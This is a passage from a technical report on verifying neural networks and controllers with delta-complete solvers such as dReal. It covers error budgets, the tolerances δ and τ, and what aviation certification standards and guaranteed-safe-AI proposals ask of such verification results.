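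The weak point of the calculation is d, because the error bound requires every combination of state and input to have a sample within that distance. In the path-following problem, the states fill a disk of radius 0.8 and the steering input ranges from −5 to 5. Covering that region takes at least 4.8 trillion balls of radius 0.0001. For a simpler system with two state variables and no input, Zhou and colleagues trained on 9 million samples. Unless they had far more data for the path-following problem, or needed to cover only the inputs the controller chooses, a d of 0.0001 is too small, and so is β.

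They knew the real equations in their experiments and report that the Lyapunov functions they found were also valid for the real systems. They acknowledge that real measurements would be noisy, which β does not yet allow for.

A constant margin also requires a larger excluded ball. V stops changing at the equilibrium, so close to it no Lyapunov function can fall faster than β, and the ball has to contain that region. Zhou and colleagues set ε to 0.4 for the pendulum, against 0.04 in the final check by Chang and colleagues, who assumed that the equations were exact. For path following the values were 0.1 and 0.01, though the two vehicle models differed. In both cases the radius of the ball is about three times as large. The margin for model error probably explains at least part of the difference.

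A margin that varies with the state can ease the problem. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows for disturbances whose upper bound depends on the state. Where the disturbance weakens near the equilibrium, the required margin can shrink too. In this report's notation, the query becomes m(x) ≤ τ(x), and δ must be small compared with the smallest value of τ(x).

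The same data can also give a smaller margin. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) looks for a region where the model's error stays below a chosen limit, using the Lipschitz constant of the error itself (the difference between the real system and the model). That constant is never larger than K_f + K_φ, and it can be much smaller if the model follows the real system closely. In Zhou and colleagues' pendulum, K_f and K_φ together contribute about 0.033 of the total error of 0.038, so halving that part would nearly halve β. But the method has to estimate the constant from samples, so its guarantee is probabilistic.

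*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) used a far smaller δ, 10⁻⁷. Many fast verifiers enclose each activation function between two straight lines, and experts have to work out safe lines by hand for every new function. LinSyn finds them automatically. For the upper line, it computes the lowest line that passes above a set of sample points on the curve. The curve may still rise above this line between the samples, so LinSyn estimates the largest overshoot with a numerical search and raises the line by that amount. dReal then checks whether the curve crosses the raised line anywhere.

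If the line only just touched the curve, the minimum margin would be zero, and the solver could return delta-sat at every δ. Paulsen and Wang therefore raise the line by slightly more than the estimated overshoot. Their text gives the extra amount as δ, but their algorithm uses 2δ + 10⁻⁶ and adds another 10⁻⁶ each time dReal fails to confirm the line. With δ at 10⁻⁷, the first extra shift is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, most of which does not depend on δ. The raised line gives the verifier a slightly looser bound that holds without any tolerance.

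They explain that a smaller δ permits a tighter line but generally takes longer to check, and that 10⁻⁷ gave tight lines in an acceptable time. Such a small value is practical because each query involves one activation function with only one or two inputs. Finding a pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second. The whole analysis is still slower than with simpler lines. On an MNIST network with Swish activations, it took 796 seconds instead of 15, but it certified 76 percent of the test images instead of 34.

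*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) checks a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using camera images. A second network generates the images from two numbers, the true distance and the car's angle to the marker, so dReal can search over all distances and angles in a range. The property checked is that the estimate is always within 0.25 meters of the true distance.

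The 0.25 is part of the requirement, not τ or δ. The margin at a given distance and angle is 0.25 minus the size of the estimation error, and Serrano and colleagues required only that it be positive. A generated image is an imperfect copy of what the camera would see, so a claim about the real car would need a τ to cover the difference. Serrano and colleagues list δ among the parameters an engineer must supply but report no value for it.

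They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and ran dReal on each. It proved the property in 218 cells and found counterexamples in 56. The run took 208 hours and left the other 126 cells, nearly a third, unknown. They note that a user can rerun such cases with a smaller δ, but cannot be sure this will settle them.

### What a smaller delta costs

Interval pruning stops when it reaches a box below a preset width, and that width shrinks in proportion to δ. Halving δ therefore splits each box in two along every input, which multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 2ⁿ for n inputs. The factor is 4 for the two inputs of the lane-marker problem, 32 for ACAS Xu, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. This is one reason Serrano and colleagues search over distance and angle instead of the 256 pixels of their images.

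The worst case arises less often than this suggests, because the solver splits down to the smallest boxes only where it cannot discard larger ones. If it returned unsat, it discarded every box before any reached the stopping width, so in the basic algorithm halving δ would change neither the search nor the run time. If the system falls clearly short of τ, a smaller δ usually adds only a few more splits around the first point that the solver cannot rule out. In experiments by Serrano and colleagues, finding counterexamples took less time than completing proofs.

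The solver is slow when the margin is just above τ over much of the input region. Suppose a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 has a margin of about 0.037 almost everywhere, and τ is 0.035. To discard a box, the solver must compute the margin on it to within 0.002. In the three-layer network with weights adding up to 10, interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of the output by up to 1,000 times the width of the box. The boxes then have to be as narrow as 0.000002, and filling the cube takes about 10¹⁷ of them. The solver would stop early and return delta-sat if δ were coarse, but it might run for years if δ were fine.

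The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to running time. Among the systems that Chang and colleagues studied, the ducted fan has six state variables and the two-link robot has four, but dReal took nine times as long to check the robot.

A smaller δ in a layered encoding does not necessarily mean more work either. In the example above, the single expression needed δ = 0.0035, and the version with one equation per neuron needed about 0.00003. Because of the factor of 1,000, a box in the single expression has to be about 0.0000035 wide before its computed output range is as narrow as δ. In the layered version, the two sides of a neuron's equation can differ by up to 11 times the width of the box, so the box has to be about 0.0000027 wide. The solver therefore examines the inputs at nearly the same resolution in both versions, although one δ is more than 100 times the other. The extra variables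 in the layered version may still slow the solver down.

It therefore makes sense to start with a δ that matches the band and to lower it after a delta-sat result only if the margin at the returned point is above τ. Each attempt needs a time limit because halving δ could make the next attempt take 2ⁿ times as long.

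## What standards of evidence ask of a verification result

Once a solver has returned unsat and the error budget fits within τ, someone outside the project may have to accept the result as evidence. Civil aviation has written rules for this in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software from the US organization RTCA. A 2011 supplement, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333), covers mathematical proof. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, the supplement lets a manufacturer count a proof toward certification without first justifying formal methods as an alternative to the usual methods.

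### Soundness in the aviation supplement

DO-333 counts an analysis as formal only if it is sound, which means that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". AbsInt, which sells program-analysis tools, quotes this condition on its page *Relation to safety standards*. A sound tool may still fail to reach an answer.

An unsat answer to a violation query can meet this condition, because a delta-complete solver with sound arithmetic returns unsat only if the original formula has no solution. A delta-sat answer does not establish whether the property holds. Returning one does not make the solver unsound, but it leaves the manufacturer without a proof to submit.

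Delta-sat becomes a problem when someone uses it as a positive claim. In the earlier example, the vehicle's best action gives a clearance of −0.0008 meters. Delta-sat is a correct answer to "does some action keep the clearance at zero or more?", but a certificate that a safe action exists would be false. The solver's result means only that some action gives a clearance of at least −0.001 meters. That claim is true but weaker than the requirement, and the aviation rules cover that problem too.

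Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while they were helping to draft it. Under the draft, a reviewer must show that the formal statement is a "conservative representation of the informal requirement", so that proving the statement also proves the requirement. A statement that clearance is at least −0.001 fails this test, while the stricter formula, which requires 0.002 when δ is 0.001, passes.

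The same test applies to the queries from earlier sections. Changing m(x) ≤ 0 to m(x) ≤ τ is conservative, but changing it to m(x) ≤ −0.01 is not. A query that leaves out a ball around the equilibrium is not a conservative version of the claim "the system returns to its equilibrium".

The draft also required manufacturers to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis. Brown and colleagues give the target computer and the limits on the data's range as examples. For a neural network, the corresponding assumptions are the arithmetic and the input box, and if either is wrong, a correct unsat may not apply to the real system. A proof about source code also needs evidence that the proven properties still hold in the program that runs. For a network, the rounding and quantization terms in an error budget serve this purpose.

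Even with all this in place, Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory for the executable code. An unsat answer can replace some tests but not all. The published supplement kept separate objectives for checking how a manufacturer used formal methods. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that one of them, FM-10, applies when the proof is about the executable code itself.

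### Sound about what, and according to whom

The definition of soundness doesn't specify which function the verified property must hold for. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its claims are true of the network over the real numbers, and practically sound if they are true of the network as deployed. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary at random. Murray observes that most soundness proofs in this field concern exact real arithmetic. For example, VerSAILLE proves a neural controller safe for an unlimited time, but Teuber and colleagues point out that its guarantee doesn't account for rounding. An unsat answer from dReal is likewise only theoretically sound unless τ covers the difference between the real-valued network and the deployed one.

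Relying on a verification result also means trusting the solver. Under a companion standard, DO-330, manufacturers must qualify tools whose output they rely on. A NASA-sponsored project studied how this would work for formal methods. It assessed theoretical soundness problems in three categories of tools and simulated the qualification of two tool sets.

A delta-complete solver is a large program that does a lot of numerical computation, so a bug could produce a false unsat. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) describes a remedy in which the solver turns its pruning steps into a logical proof and a separate checker validates it. A reviewer then has to trust the checker, which can be much simpler than the solver.

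The verification competition instead puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes a result. Ladner and colleagues accept an unsat answer unless another tool refutes it. That suits a contest in which nobody knows the right answers, but a regulator who followed the same rule would certify every system whose failures are hard to find.

### European guidance on machine learning

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out what the agency expects of machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

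Several of EASA's objectives concern numerical error. The applicant has to state in advance how far the outputs of the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, may differ from those of the trained model. The applicant then has to show that converting and optimizing the model stays within those tolerances and preserves its required properties. EASA expects the last step to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Another option it lists is to rerun the same test data and check that the results match. It also asks for an assessment of differences between the training and verification platforms, such as different mathematical libraries, unless the applicant verifies all the properties on the target platform. It says specific guidance for graphics processors still has to be developed, partly because their timing can be non-deterministic.

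These tolerances belong in the error budget E, not in δ. If the applicant allows the margin to differ by 0.002, the engineer has to add 0.002 to E and choose τ accordingly.

EASA's objectives for verifying and implementing a trained model do not mention a solver's tolerance or the soundness of formal tools. The symbol δ does appear nearby, but there it is the probability that a bound on the generalization gap fails. This gap is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. One reviewer could therefore read "δ = 0.001" in a certificate as a solver's tolerance, while another reads it as the probability that such a bound fails.

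EASA calls formal methods for robustness promising but limited for now to local evaluations. It suggests using optimization tools to search for inputs that cause the model to make errors, then retraining on them. Delta-sat answers are good enough for this purpose, as they were for training Lyapunov functions.

In the ForMuLA project, EASA also worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace to apply formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, which helps ground crews plan maintenance. The summary in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behavior but need further development before they scale to larger models. It mentions neither numerical error nor solver tolerance.

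The checks that Cofer (2023) of Collins outlined for this network include monotonicity, where a tolerance matters a great deal. Suppose the estimate should never rise as wear increases. The solver searches for a violation, meaning two wear levels, w₂ ≥ w₁, with a higher estimate at w₂. As in the SoftSign example, delta-sat is a correct answer at every δ, because two equal wear levels give equal estimates. If the requirement is instead that the estimate never rise by an hour or more, a monotonic network meets it with a one-hour margin, and a solver with a small δ must return unsat. The certificate should then state the one-hour allowance.

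More detailed rules are being drafted. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly drafting ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) includes formal methods among the standard's topics. Jahn (2025), in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, told a meeting of the US aviation regulator that the target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 among the standards under development.

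### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar standard of evidence for AI in general. A developer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then supply an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

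Standards of evidence accept weaker guarantees when a direct proof isn't feasible. A verifier may prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, or prove that the system will eventually satisfy the specification given more data or computation. Although approximate, each guarantee is a true statement about how safe the system is. Delta-sat gives no such statement, because it sets no lower limit on the margin.

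A solver with a tolerance can still provide evidence. An unsat answer with a checkable proof fits the description of a verifier's output. So does an unsat answer to m(x) ≤ −0.001, but whoever writes the specification has to decide whether a shortfall of less than 0.001 is acceptable.

Critics have mostly objected to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification draws conclusions from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. In the terms used for controllers, his objection is about E. An engineer can bound how far a model of a pendulum is from the machine. Nobody knows how to do the same for the spread of a pathogen or the behavior of a crowd, so a proof about a model of either is of little use, however exact the solver is.

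Delta-complete solvers have so far handled small networks and control systems. Other, faster verifiers have handled networks with more than a million neurons, mostly to show that small changes to one input don't change its output label. Nobody has proved in this way that a large language model is safe. The obstacle is the lack of a formula m(x) that measures how far a text is from being harmful, not the choice of δ.

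### What a claim has to state

A reader can judge a verification claim only if its authors report the following:

- the query as given to the solver, and whether unsat or delta-sat is the answer that supports the claim;
- the encoding, including units, scaling factors and the declared range of each variable;
- δ, and any separate setting for the size of box at which the solver stops;
- τ, in the units of the requirement;
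- the error budget E, with each term and the reason to believe that it is an upper bound;
- the region of inputs, and any states, times or cases left out of it;
- the arithmetic that the proof assumes, the arithmetic of the deployed system, and whether the solver rounds outward;
- the number of queries that ended in delta-sat, and how many of those turned out to be real violations, how many later became unsat, and how many remain open.

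If every query returned unsat, δ and the scaling factors cannot weaken the proof, but a reviewer still needs the encoding to check that the formula matches the requirement. δ and the scaling factors matter far more when some answers are delta-sat or when the claim is that something exists.

Zhou and colleagues' work on neural Lyapunov controllers is a useful test because it came closest to deriving a margin from an error budget. They claim "stability guarantees" in their title. For the vehicle that follows a circular path, the solver searches for a state where the Lyapunov function V fails to fall faster than β, so they need an unsat answer. They report δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, where β serves as τ. The earlier delta-sat answers only guided the training, and the claim rests on the final unsat.

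The region is a disk of radius 0.8 around the equilibrium, minus a ball of radius about 0.32 that takes up 16 percent of the disk's area. The query therefore cannot show that the vehicle converges to its path, and a claim of stability should mention the excluded ball.

The budget comes to about 0.0988, which leaves 0.0012 of β for everything it omits. None of its five numbers bounds the controller's rounding error. For a small controller in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.0012 may well be enough, but a reader has to take that on trust.

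The largest doubt is still the sampling distance d of 0.0001, which a reader cannot check without the number of samples. Suppose they had 9 million, as they did for a simpler system. If the samples had to cover every steering input, d would be at least about 0.008, and β would have to exceed 5.5. If they had to cover only the steering the controller chooses, d would still be at least 0.00027, and the error bound would be about 0.21, twice the β they used. Covering the disk at a distance of 0.0001 takes at least 64 million samples. With fewer, the unsat answer is a proof only about their learned model of the vehicle, and extending it to the real vehicle is a conjecture.
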